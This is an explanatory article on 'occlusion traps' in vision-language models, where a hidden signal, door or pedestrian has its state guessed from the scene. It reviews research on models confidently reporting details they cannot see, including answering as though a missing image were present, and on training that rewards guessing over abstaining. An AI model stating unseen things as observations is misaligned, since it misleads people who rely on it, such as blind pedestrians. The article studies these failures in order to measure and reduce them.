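# Occlusion traps in vision-language models: reporting the state of signals, doors and pedestrians that cannot be seen

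## What an occlusion trap is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs and answer questions about them, and engineers increasingly use them to describe scenes to other machines. Occlusion occurs when something nearer the camera, the occluder, hides all or part of an object. An occlusion trap is a scene in which an occluder hides the evidence for an object's state while the surroundings suggest one particular state. A state is a property that can change while the object stays the same, such as whether a signal is red or green, a door is open or closed, or a pedestrian is waiting or stepping out. "Occlusion trap" is a descriptive name rather than a standard term. Researchers have mostly studied the failure of reporting unseen states under other headings, such as abstention and occlusion perception,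 and seldom with signals or doors as the objects.

Suppose a photograph shows a tall van parked just short of a street crossing. The top of a signal pole is visible above the van's roof, but the van hides all the lamps of the pedestrian signal. Two cars have stopped at the line and several people stand at the kerb. A user asks a VLM what the pedestrian signal shows, and it answers "walk". The answer may be correct, but the model cannot have seen which lamp was lit.

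### From image to answer

Most open VLMs share a design with three main parts, which Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, set out:

1. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers, or features.
2. A projector, usually a small network, translates those features into the form in which the language model takes in words. The results are visual tokens.
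3. A language model, also called the decoder, processes the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence and produces the answer a piece at a time.

Most of the parameters in Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the small models in their study, are in the language model, which has about 1.7 billion. The encoder has about 300 million and the projector 100 million.

Some designs also compress the visual tokens before they reach the language model. In *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?*, Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma (2026) examined the visual-token merger, which does this in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. In 163 cases where the model had failed a question about occlusion, spatial information that they could recover inside the encoder became inaccessible after the merger. They present this as a finding about one model, and it may not hold for others.

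In the street photograph, the patches where the signal would be show the side of a van, and their features mostly describe that. Nothing in the sequence marks a place where lamps are missing. The model has to infer that the signal is hidden from the pole top above the roof, the question about a signal, and the absence of lamps anywhere in view. The question also presupposes that the signal shows something readable. The decoder will produce some continuation, and "walk" is a fluent one. It often produces "walk" rather than "the van is in the way" because of the scene prior, which is what the model has learned to expect in scenes of that kind before it uses any evidence about the object in question.

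### What the occluder leaves in view

Partial occlusion leaves some of the object visible, while full occlusion leaves nothing, or too little to use. For the rendered indoor scenes in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the boundary between the two at 5% of the object's pixels. For partial occlusion, they kept only the questions that human reviewers could reliably answer from what remained visible. For full occlusion, they still counted "is it visible?" as answerable, but treated "Cannot determine" as the correct response to any question that required access to the hidden object.

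Whether a question can be answered therefore depends on both the question and the view, and for questions about state, the share of visible pixels can be a poor guide. If the van stood a little further back, the pole and most of the signal housing might be visible while a ladder on the roof rack still covered the lamps, so the signal's colour would remain unknown. A narrow gap between the van and a tree might instead show only the lit green figure. That might be 3% of the signal, which counts as full occlusion under the 5% rule, yet it would be enough to show that the signal is green. The rule suits the questions Zhang and colleagues asked about position, depth and size, but it works less well when the answer depends on a small lamp on a large object.

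Only the top of the pole is visible in the original photograph. It is good evidence that a signal exists, but it doesn't show the signal's colour, since the pole looks the same whichever lamp is lit. A picture can establish that an object is present without establishing its state.

There is also some evidence that models can internally register an object's presence without registering its state. Theodoridis and colleagues used a driving simulator to make sets of street images that differed in a single respect, such as whether a pedestrian was there or which way an object faced. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to tell the images apart. The probes could detect presence from the middle layers of the encoder through to the last layer of the language model. The researchers found no comparable explicit encoding of whether an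 object faced left or right in any of the six models. This evidence is related to the trap but does not test it, because the objects were in plain view, the property studied was orientation rather than colour, and every model had fewer than 4 billion parameters. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a model that correctly reports a signal's presence has also registered what the signal shows.

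### Amodal completion

People constantly perceive whole objects from their visible parts, mostly without noticing. This is called amodal completion. A common example, which Nanay (2018) uses throughout *The Importance of Amodal Completion in Everyday Perception*, is a cat behind a picket fence, which the viewer perceives as a cat and not a row of cat slices. In *From Michotte Until Today*, Scherzer and Faul (2019) discuss the demonstrations of Albert Michotte, the psychologist who introduced the term. Two rectangles with a small gap between them look like two rectangles, but if a pencil covers the gap, they look like one long rectangle that passes underneath.

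According to the review *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion*, an infinite number of completions would fit any set of visible fragments, so the problem has no unique solution. Completion works because the world contains few of these possibilities. Edges tend to continue in the same direction behind an occluder, and many objects are symmetrical. *Perceptual organization and visual awareness* points out that continuing a contour smoothly can give one shape while making the whole symmetrical gives another. Knowledge doesn't always help either. Briscoe (2011), in *Mental Imagery and the Varieties of Amodal Perception*, reproduces a figure in which the neighbouring shapes suggest that a partly covered shape is an octagon, but the visual system completes it as a different shape.

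Even with such errors, completing a shape is usually sound, because the hidden part varies with the visible part. Nanay argues that completion draws on contextual information that does co-vary with the scene, and that how far to trust it depends on how reliable it is, which is an empirical question. The hidden stretch of the signal pole is tightly linked to the visible part, so if the top moved a metre to the left, the part behind the van would move with it. The lamps have no such link to what is visible, because the controller switches them every minute or so without changing how the pole, the housing or the van looks.

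When part of an object is hidden, human vision seems to supply little beyond its shape. On the usual definition, which Scherzer and Faul discuss at length, the completed part has no visible brightness or colour. In their example of a half-covered face, a viewer perceives that the head continues behind the occluder. The viewer may also imagine the missing eye and the skin tone, but those details come from knowledge of faces. Briscoe separates completion that the stimulus drives from "cognitive" completion, which uses memory. For example, when a rectangle covers the front half of a horse, viewers supply the front of a horse and not of an armadillo. Nanay classes all of this as mental imagery and Briscoe objects, but both accept that some completion relies on background knowledge.

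Nanay also gives an example of a hidden state, in which someone stands with their hands in their pockets. An observer assumes there are fingers in the pockets but has no definite idea of what they are doing. If the observer attends to what the fingers are doing, more definite positions may come to mind, at least partly from the observer's own expectations. Asking a VLM about a hidden signal can prompt the same step. The answer "walk" supplies a detail that stimulus-driven completion leaves blank, and it resembles the imagined eye more than the continued outline. This analogy does not show that a VLM processes images as people do.

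VLMs are weak even at the sound kind of completion, where a viewer can reasonably answer from visible parts and general knowledge. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as how many tyres a partly covered truck has, or what the whole of a partly covered wheelchair sign looks like. The 22 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, did much worse than three human volunteers, and their descriptions of complete objects got worse as the occluder covered more. Many also did no better than chance at judging whether an object was partly covered at all. Maheshwari and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, on tasks such as predicting which objects would come into view if someone removed the one in front. Six models scored between 6% and 45% on such tasks, compared with 53% to 97% when they had to plan how to rearrange objects in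 plain view. Better completion would help with the truck but not with the signal, whose colour cannot be recovered from contours.

### Acceptable answers, and confabulation

A model asked about the signal can respond acceptably in more than one way. The table gives an example of each, and its last row shows the failure.

| Kind of answer | Example | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answer | "The signal shows 'walk'; the green figure is lit." | The image shows the lamps, or something that depends on them |
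| Labelled inference | "The van hides the signal. The stopped cars suggest 'walk', but I cannot see it." | The cue is real and the answer names what is hidden |
| Abstention | "The image does not show what the signal displays." | The image does not settle the question |
| Confabulation | "The signal shows 'walk'", with the lamps out of view | Never |

An image can support an answer about a signal's state without showing its lamps. A second signal for the same crossing, visible on the far side of the road, would be enough. So would a clear reflection in a shop window, although few models could be expected to use it. When Maheshwari and colleagues asked models which objects produced the reflections in an image, none scored above 7%.

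A labelled inference is useful because it lets the reader weigh the cue, and in this scene the cues are poor. Drivers also stop for a queue ahead, or in the interval when every direction has a red light. The people at the kerb may be about to cross, but the fact that they are still standing there fits "don't walk" at least as well. Abstention is right only where the image leaves the question open. If someone asked whether the photograph contained a van and the model replied "cannot determine", that would be a different mistake, called a false abstention.

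Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, define a confabulation as a confident response that the visual evidence does not support. They tested models on simulated physics videos in which, for example, an opaque wall hides the outcome of a collision, and classified about 100 confabulations from each of six models. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of these reported seeing something that was not in the video. Simulated physics videos are very different from street photographs, but the result suggests that a model that is wrong about the signal behind the van will more often report seeing a lit green figure than reason badly from the stopped cars.

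This definition does not require the answer to be false, although many definitions of confabulation in the clinical literature do. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues against those definitions with the case of a patient who has no access to the facts of his own life and, when asked his age, happens to give the right number without remembering anything. Bernecker also rejects definitions based on poor grounds, and holds that a confabulated memory is one that does not depend in the proper way on the earlier representation it seems to recall.

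His subject is human memory, but the idea of dependence carries over well. If the signal changes from "walk" to "don't walk" while the van stays put and nothing else moves, the photograph is the same, pixel for pixel, so the model has no basis for a different answer. If falsehood were part of the definition, the same response to the same image would be a confabulation at one moment and a good answer half a minute later, which would make the definition useless for judging a model. A model should be judged on whether the image supports its answer, and in this case the image never does.

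Ordinary perception can fail this test as well. In *Amodal Completion and Knowledge*, Helton and Nanay argue that amodal completion can give a person knowledge of an object's hidden parts even in some cases where the person would have held the same belief had it been false. For example, someone who sees a plank pass behind a post would believe there was one plank even if there were two short ones, end to end. Other philosophers dispute that completion by itself yields knowledge. But even if Helton and Nanay are right, the signal is different because planks rarely meet exactly behind a post, whereas a pedestrian signal shows "don't walk" for a good part of every cycle.

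### Who relies on the answers

When a blind pedestrian asks a phone whether it is time to cross, the most important part of the reply may be whether the signal shows "walk" or a van is hiding it. Unlike a sighted user, the pedestrian cannot look up and correct the model, and a fluent, made-up answer sounds exactly like an observation.

In automated driving, the recipient is often another piece of software. Theodoridis and colleagues describe systems in which a VLM makes high-level decisions about the vehicle's behaviour and a separate module turns them into a path, and others in which the VLM produces the path or the control signals itself. Onboard hardware limits many of these systems to small models. If the VLM passes on "pedestrian signal shows 'walk'", the message does not indicate whether the lamps were in view, and the planning module has no photograph to check it against.

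The problem takes another form in robots, whose models may output movements and no words. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) deals with cases where the scene itself blocks the robot's view. It trains a model to generate the view from a second, better-placed camera, then choose an action using both the real and generated images. The model is explicitly completing the scene, which is reasonable for the position of a cup behind a box, because the visible layout constrains where the cup can be. If the robot needs to know whether a hidden valve is open, and nothing in view depends on the valve, the generated image can only show a guess.

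## How a scene prior becomes an answer

A model asked about the signal behind the van can draw on what such scenes are usually like and on whatever the pixels show about the lamps. Bayes' rule states how the two should combine. Let *s* be the state of the signal, *c* the visible scene (the crossing, the stopped cars, the people at the kerb) and *x* the pixels covering the place where the lamps would be. Then

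P(s | x, c) = P(x | s, c) × P(s | c) / Σ [P(x | s′, c) × P(s′ | c)]

where the sum runs over every possible state s′. P(s | c) is the scene prior. P(x | s, c) is the likelihood, the probability of getting those pixels if the signal were in state *s*. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the state once the pixels have been taken into account.

In the photograph, *x* is the side of a van. The van looks the same whichever lamp is lit, so the likelihood is the same number for "walk" and for "don't walk". That number appears in every term above and below the line and cancels, and since the priors add up to 1, what remains is

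P(s | x, c) = P(s | c)

The posterior equals the scene prior. A sharper vision encoder wouldn't change this, because the covered region contains nothing about the lamps to encode.

VLMs do not carry out this calculation explicitly, but the rule sets a standard for what an answer can claim. It also separates two errors that can produce similar answers. In an occlusion trap, there is no evidence about the state, and the model presents the prior as an observation. Many published experiments study a different error, in which the evidence is in plain view but the model reports the expected thing anyway. Their results may not apply when the evidence is missing.

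### The van scene in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that the prior for "walk" is 0.8 in scenes like this one. With the lamps hidden, the posterior is also 0.8, so a model that always answers "walk" is wrong 20% of the time. If the model instead samples answers in proportion to their probability, it says "don't walk" in a fifth of its replies, and its error rate rises to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%.

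Whether one error in five is tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a wrong "walk" carries a penalty of 50, because someone may step into traffic, and a needless wait carries a penalty of 1. If the chance of error is *e*, the average penalty is 50*e* for answering "walk" and at most 1 for abstaining. Answering is therefore better only when *e* is below about 2%. (The exact threshold is 1 in 51, because a wait is needless only if the signal did show "walk".) With the lamps hidden, *e* is 20%, so the average penalty for answering is 10.

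The image may also show a faint green reflection in a shop window, which is nine times as likely to appear when the signal shows "walk" as when it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 9. The prior odds on "walk" are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and multiplying them by 9 gives 36 to 1, a probability of about 0.97. The chance of error is still 2.7%, which is too high. To justify an answer, the reflection would need a likelihood ratio above 12.25, or above 49 if the prior probability were 0.5.

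| What the image shows | Likelihood ratio for "walk" | Probability of "walk" | Average cost of answering "walk" | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The van only | 1 | 0.80 | 10 | Abstain |
| A faint reflection | 9 | 0.973 | 1.35 | Abstain |
| A clearer reflection | 15 | 0.984 | 0.82 | Answer |
| The lit green figure | 1,000 | 0.9998 | 0.01 | Answer |

The example assumes the prior is accurate, meaning that "walk" is lit in 80% of such scenes where people use the model. But a model learns from photographs and text, and photographers may prefer crossings with people on them. If the true share at this crossing were 30%, the answer "walk" would be wrong 70% of the time, and the difference between the prior and the true share would not be visible in the picture.

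### Where the expectation comes from

The best-documented source of scene priors is co-occurrence, or how often things appear together in training data. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) hypothesized that models invent objects that are frequent in their training data or that often accompany the objects in view, such as a mouse and keyboard with a laptop. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), captions with invented objects tended to have higher co-occurrence scores than captions without them.

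Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured the effect on accuracy. They counted word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, and computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair:

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

PMI is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they occur together more often. It therefore separates the strength of a pairing from how common each word is. Qu and Xie generated images of 200,000 pairs and had CLIP, an image encoder that many VLMs use, classify one of the two objects. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest. They also pasted small pictures of other objects onto ordinary photographs, and accuracy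 was lower when the pasted object rarely accompanied the main one.

They then tested LLaVA-1.5, a VLM built on CLIP. On questions whose correct answer was "yes", the model said "yes" more often when the words in the question had a high PMI (r = 0.77). Qu and Xie interpret this as a bias towards "yes" whatever the image contains. That may be right, but a model that was better at recognising familiar pairs would produce the same correlation on those questions. Most of their evidence is correlational, because they varied the test images but not the encoder's original training data.

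Which objects appear together is also a different matter from what state an object is in. *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) comes closer by extending the idea to typical behaviour, such as a chef cooking rather than driving a car. That expectation resembles the expectation that people at the kerb have a green light. But none of these studies counted how often a lit "walk" figure accompanies stopped cars, so the claim that models learn a prior for the signal in this way is an extrapolation.

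Captions may explain why a model is so unlikely to reply that "the van is in the way". *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines reporting bias, the tendency of people to leave out information that seems obvious or irrelevant. For example, a caption for a picture of a dog and a cat would rarely mention that there are no parrots. The researchers searched several training sets for negation words and checked samples of 100 captions by hand to see whether the negation described something about the image. They estimate that such negations appear in 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a large web collection, and in 3.2% of the training data for Molmo, an open VLM. For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions.

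Kamath and colleagues also found that open models scored on average 54 points below people in tests of negation, counting, spatial relations and time. More data and larger models did not remove the weakness by default, but training on descriptions collected to include the missing information helped. This supports the idea that models do badly at these tasks because captions omit the relevant information. The researchers did not count mentions of occlusion. People probably leave out hidden objects for the same reasons they leave out absent ones, but this is conjecture.

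A strong expectation would do little harm if models abstained when they had nothing else to go on. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation reward guessing instead, because most tests penalise admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0, guessing "walk" scores 0.8 on average, and even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that use this kind of all-or-nothing grading, and notes that the human raters whose preferences help train models often favour confident answers.

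Experiments on text-only language models provide good evidence that rewards affect guessing. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the language model Qwen3-8B rarely abstained at first, even on questions it got wrong. After training with a reward that gave an expression of uncertainty as much credit as a correct answer, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test set, PopQA, and 27.5% in another, GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise shows that changing the reward for abstaining shifts the balance between accuracy and false answers. Whether rewards also explain a VLM's answer about a hidden signal is still conjecture, though plausible, because the decoder of a VLM is a language model.

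In *Mirage*, a Stanford-led study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) offer a related hypothesis about VLMs. A model trained on images, questions and correct answers can learn to ignore the image if the question alone is enough to predict the answer. To see how far this shortcut could go, they trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat leading VLMs that had the images and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording and structure of the questions evidently made many of the answers predictable. The result does not establish that commercial VLMs learned the same shortcut.

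### When the evidence is in plain view

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether expectations override visible evidence. They changed one element in images of familiar things, such as adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, or removing a piece from a chessboard. They then asked five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutrally worded questions, mostly counting questions. The models scored 100% on unaltered images and 17.05% on altered ones.

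Counting is hard for VLMs, so low accuracy alone would not show that expectation caused the errors. The researchers specified in advance the answer that common knowledge would suggest for each image, and 75.70% of all answers to the altered images matched it. If the models were only bad at counting, their wrong answers would have varied more.

Much of the bias towards the expected answer came from the surroundings. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of expected answers fell to 35.12%. They also cropped the animal pictures, which may also have helped, but the drop in expected answers is large. For the van scene, this suggests that the cars and the people at the kerb could bias the answer towards "walk" even when a lamp is partly visible and shows something else, as well as when it is hidden.

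One of their tasks resembles reporting a hidden state more closely than the others do. The researchers drew grids in which the number of circles or tally marks per cell rises from the edges to the centre, and then changed one cell to break the pattern. Because they invented these grids, the models could not have learned the expected number from the internet. It came from the neighbouring cells, much as the expectation of "walk" comes from the stopped cars. The models gave the right count for the changed cell 22.44% of the time and the count implied by its neighbours 43.45% of the time. The changed cell was always visible. The experiment did not test a covered cell, but the models would then have had no evidence against the neighbours' number and would presumably have given it more often.

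In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if a part was present, rather than how many there were. They edited 118 photographs to remove a part the object would normally have, such as the horizontal stabiliser on an aircraft's tail, and checked every edit by eye. Ten models had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models correctly reported the part as visible in 93.2% to 98.3% of the original photographs. They correctly answered "not visible" for between 44.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 75.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of the edited ones.

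Qwen 3.5 Flash called the missing part clearly visible in 51.7% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 16.1%, but in another 39.8% it chose "hard to see", which sounds cautious but still means that the part is in the picture. In a further test, the researchers gave each model a simulated report from an object detector that had failed to find the part. Most models still scored below 75%, and the best reached 82.2%. More reasoning did not help GPT-5.2 either. It scored 65.3% with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest setting, though the difference is not statistically significant.

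These questions resemble the trap because they ask what is visible. A model that reports a missing stabiliser as visible might well do the same with hidden lamps. But the place where the stabiliser should be was in full view, whereas the van covers the lamps. Some models explained a missing part by saying that something hid it or that it lay outside the frame. One model zoomed in on the aircraft's tail, got a clear view of the gap, and attributed it to the crop. Saying that something is in the way is wrong for an edited aircraft but right for a signal behind a van, so a habit that lowers a model's score on this test might help it with a hidden signal.

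Expectations about essential parts are also unusually strong, because nearly every airliner has a stabiliser, whereas a signal shows "walk" only part of the time. Guo and colleagues ran some of the same models on RH-Bench, an earlier test that they consider easier because it relies on weaker associations. Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.0% there, compared with 70.3% on the missing-parts test, and Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 75.6% compared with 47.5%. The two tests differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that stronger priors produce more errors. The researchers stress that 118 images can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

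A model can make these errors even when its vision encoder has captured the relevant information. Vo and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the number of legs from vision encoders with 95.26% accuracy, and they suspect that the language model distorts the information afterwards. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, reached a similar conclusion by adding worked examples to the prompt. On images that conflicted with expectation, accuracy rose by 27.2% for Qwen3-VL 235B and by 15.1% for the 32B version, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Vo and colleagues had also tried examples of altered images, but they did not help. The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Examples can only draw a model's attention to evidence that the image contains. When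 the van blocks the lamps, examples could at most teach the model to say that the lamps are hidden.

### When something covers the evidence

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, came closer to real occlusion by covering the object in question. They tested seven open models, most of them on POPE-style yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in a photograph. For this part of the study, they kept only questions whose correct answer was "yes". They then blacked out the object's pixels, which left its silhouette, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or used an image editor to replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the share of "yes" answers on POPE.

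| Model | Object visible | Object's pixels black | Whole rectangle black | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Molmo-7B | 94% | 67% | 46% | not reported |

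The silhouette results are the weakest evidence of a problem, because a black shape like a baseball glove at the end of a player's arm is a fair reason to answer that there is a glove. A black rectangle removes that shape, but the models still answered "yes" 44% to 84% of the time. Those answers were true of the original photograph, but little in the altered image supported them except the type of scene. After a swap, "yes" was false, and the models still gave that answer in 27% to 63% of cases.

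To find out why the models kept answering "yes", Lan and colleagues measured the margin between the two replies, log p(yes) − log p(no). With no image, the margin was close to zero. With the object covered but the rest of the photograph visible, it was lower than before but still clearly positive. So the wording of the question was not enough to produce the answer, and the visible surroundings contributed. Of the experiments discussed here, this one shows most directly that a scene prior can replace covered evidence.

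The models also seldom abstained. When the researchers added "unknown" as a third option and blacked out 75% of the image, no model chose it more than 9% of the time. When they instead mixed the image heavily with random noise, Gemma-3-12B chose "unknown" in 78% of cases and Qwen3-VL-32B in 81%, while the other five models stayed at 16% or below. A parked van is more like a clean black patch than noise, because everything around it remains sharp. If that sharpness explains the difference, ordinary occlusion may be less likely to prompt an abstention than a badly degraded photograph.

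This study asked whether an object was present, while the trap concerns an object's state, and the surroundings are usually better evidence of presence than of state. A black rectangle is also a less natural obstruction in a street photograph than a van. The size of the effect depends on the questions. On MME, another benchmark, blacking out the rectangle cut "yes" answers to between 20% and 45%. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

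### When there is no image

Without an image, no pixels favour one state over another, so under the Bayesian argument the answer depends only on the prior. Asadi and colleagues tested this condition with Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, such as what number is on a licence plate or whether an X-ray is abnormal. They sent the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 without attaching images or mentioning that any were missing. On average, the models answered with confident visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, gave the number of a Texas licence plate.

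Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as evaluation prompts often do, made this worse. Most models then answered as if they had an image in 90% to 100% of cases. GPT-5, used as an automated judge, checked each reply for any expression of doubt or mention of a missing image. These rates are for models accessed through APIs. In the companies' own chat applications, the models pointed out the missing image more often, unless the prompt said there was an attachment.

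The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical image, 200 times each. Overall, it diagnosed disease far more often than it reported normal findings, contrary to what one might expect, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the common diagnoses. This may be because medical images and the text around them over-represent serious illness, though the study did not trace the cause. A model's expectation of "walk" could likewise differ from how often real crossings show it, so the 0.8 in the worked example should not be taken as a model's likely accuracy.

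Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six established benchmarks with the images removed, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. This seems to conflict with the results of Lan and colleagues, whose models fell to roughly chance on POPE without images, but the difference probably comes from the benchmarks. POPE consists of short questions about whether objects are present, while medical and academic questions often include a case description and answer options that narrow the possibilities. A question such as "what does the pedestrian signal show?" contains very little information about the answer, so most of the expectation in the van scene would have to come from the visible street.

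That limits how far the missing-image results apply. They show that leading models can describe things they have not seen, in the same tone as things they have, but not how often this happens when a real photograph contains nearly everything except the part that matters. A hidden lamp is also harder to guard against than a missing image, because software can check whether an image arrived but has no equally simple way to check what a van covers.

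Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions from three benchmarks with an added sentence saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three. They infer that a model works differently when it behaves as though it has an image than when it is told to guess, although they did not examine its internal activity. Telling the model about the missing evidence was enough to change its answers, but a pedestrian who cannot see the van has no way to do so.

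## Whether the model registers that something is hidden

A model that answers "walk" when a van covers the lamps may have failed in one of two ways. It may not have registered that the lamps are hidden, and so had no information to counter the scene prior. Or its activations may have distinguished the blocked view from a clear one without this affecting the answer. Theodoridis and colleagues call the first a perceptual failure, where a linear probe cannot recover the relevant information from the model's activations, and the second a cognitive failure, where the probe can recover it but the model still answers wrongly.

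In an occlusion trap, no model could encode the colour of the lamps, so the relevant information is that they are out of view. A model that answers "walk" may have failed to encode this (a perceptual failure) or encoded it but failed to use it (a cognitive failure). A user can't tell which from the answer alone, but the two failures should lead to different responses to other questions. If the failure is perceptual, the model should be unable to say whether the signal is hidden, and permission to say "I don't know" should make it abstain about as often on clear views as on blocked ones. If the failure is cognitive, the same permission should make it abstain mainly when the view is blocked.

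### Missed occluders

The most direct evidence of perceptual failure comes from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, O-Bench. They took photographs in which the target object was fully visible, generated a second object with an image model, and pasted it in at a plausible position, so they knew exactly what it covered. In one task, people and models had to say whether the target was partly occluded, without being told what might be in front of it. People were right 96.7% of the time. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right about 77% of the time, and Claude 4 Opus 51.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

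Most of the open models recognised fewer than half of the real occlusions because they tended to answer "no". In another task, the models estimated how much of the object was covered by choosing among four ranges, each five percentage points wide. Their average accuracy was 27.3%, barely better than guessing, while people scored 79%. The open models' wrong answers were also underestimates 61.1% of the time. Larger models were not reliably more accurate. On the yes-or-no task, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 56.7% and the 72-billion version 51.6%.

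A model with this tendency might treat the pole top above the van as a signal in plain view. But O-Bench measures only answers, and a wrong "no" could also come from a model that encoded the overlap and failed to report it. There is a hint of this in a third task, where the questions named both objects, as in "Is the modern building partially occluded by the sailboat?" Claude 4 Opus scored 72.2%, about 21 points more than when the question left out the occluder. If its vision encoder had lost the overlap, naming the sailboat should not have helped so much. The two sets of questions are not matched, though, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse when the question named both objects. O-Bench also excludes images in which the target was too heavily covered to recognise, so its results do not cover full occlusion.

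### Distance and lost detail

The street scenes of Theodoridis and colleagues give another reason to expect perceptual failures in traffic. As an object moved further from the camera, their probes quickly became worse at separating images that differed in one respect, even if that was whether the object was there. A model may therefore encode little about a signal pole at the far end of a long street, and so have no basis for detecting that a van covers most of it. Distance is an imperfect stand-in for occlusion, because it shrinks the van along with the signal, whereas a van that blocks the signal from close to the camera is large and sharp.

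The same experiments also produced cognitive failures, in which a probe could read the answer from the activations but the model gave a different one. Both kinds of failure occur in small VLMs on very simple questions about traffic. Theodoridis and colleagues caution that in a perceptual failure, the concept that a linear probe cannot find may still be present in a form that only a more complex classifier could read.

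Maheshwari and colleagues based their finding about the visual-token merger in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on activation patching, a method that damages the model's input and then repairs its internal activity at one site at a time. For each of the 163 wrong answers about occlusion, the test had three steps:

1. They recorded the probability that the model gave to its original answer, or more exactly to the token it ranked first. Call this p(clean).
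2. They replaced some image patches with random noise, either those showing the object named in the question or those at the depth where the correct answer lay. The probability of the original answer then usually fell, to p(damaged).
3. They restored the original activity at one site and measured the probability again, as p(restored).

The recovery score is the share of the lost probability that came back:

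recovery = [p(restored) − p(damaged)] / [p(clean) − p(damaged)]

Recovery was close to 1 throughout the vision encoder. It dropped to between 0.15 and 0.30 at the merger stage and returned to 1 at the first layer of the language model. The claim that spatial information becomes inaccessible at the merger is based on this drop.

The scores do not establish that. In the undamaged run, everything the first language-model layer held about the picture had come through the mergers. If restoring that layer brings the answer back completely, the mergers must have passed on whatever the answer depended on. The model also has four mergers, a main one and three that take features from earlier points in the encoder. Restoring only one leaves damaged features in the others, which could cause at least part of the dip. And because the experiment covered only failures, the restored answer was the wrong one,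 and the information behind it need not include the correct order of objects in depth.

They also found that noise over the named object changed the model's answers more than noise over the region where the correct answer lay. Only a small minority of the answers were insensitive to both. Most of the mistakes therefore depended on the picture, but on the wrong part of it. An answer of "walk" that depends on the stopped cars, and hardly at all on the place where the lamps should be, would fit the same pattern.

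### Abstention with and without an invitation

The strongest evidence for cognitive failure comes from TRAPSBench, a set of simulated physics videos by Pramono and colleagues. It contains 1,404 matched pairs. One item in each pair has a definite answer, which the simulator supplies, and the other has a single change that makes the question unanswerable.

| Group | Pairs | What makes the second item unanswerable |
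|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 202 | An occluder, such as a wall, covers the outcome |
| Chaotic motion | 500 | The video stops before the outcome, for example while dice are still tumbling |
| Unobservable detail | 202 | The video is unchanged, but the question asks for something it cannot show |
| False premise | 500 | The video is unchanged, but the question makes no sense, such as one about the weight of a colour |

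The researchers tested 16 models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Six were Gemini models, five were versions of GPT-5, three were versions of Qwen3-VL, and the other two were Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. Three language models read each answer without seeing the video and decided by majority vote whether it was an abstention.

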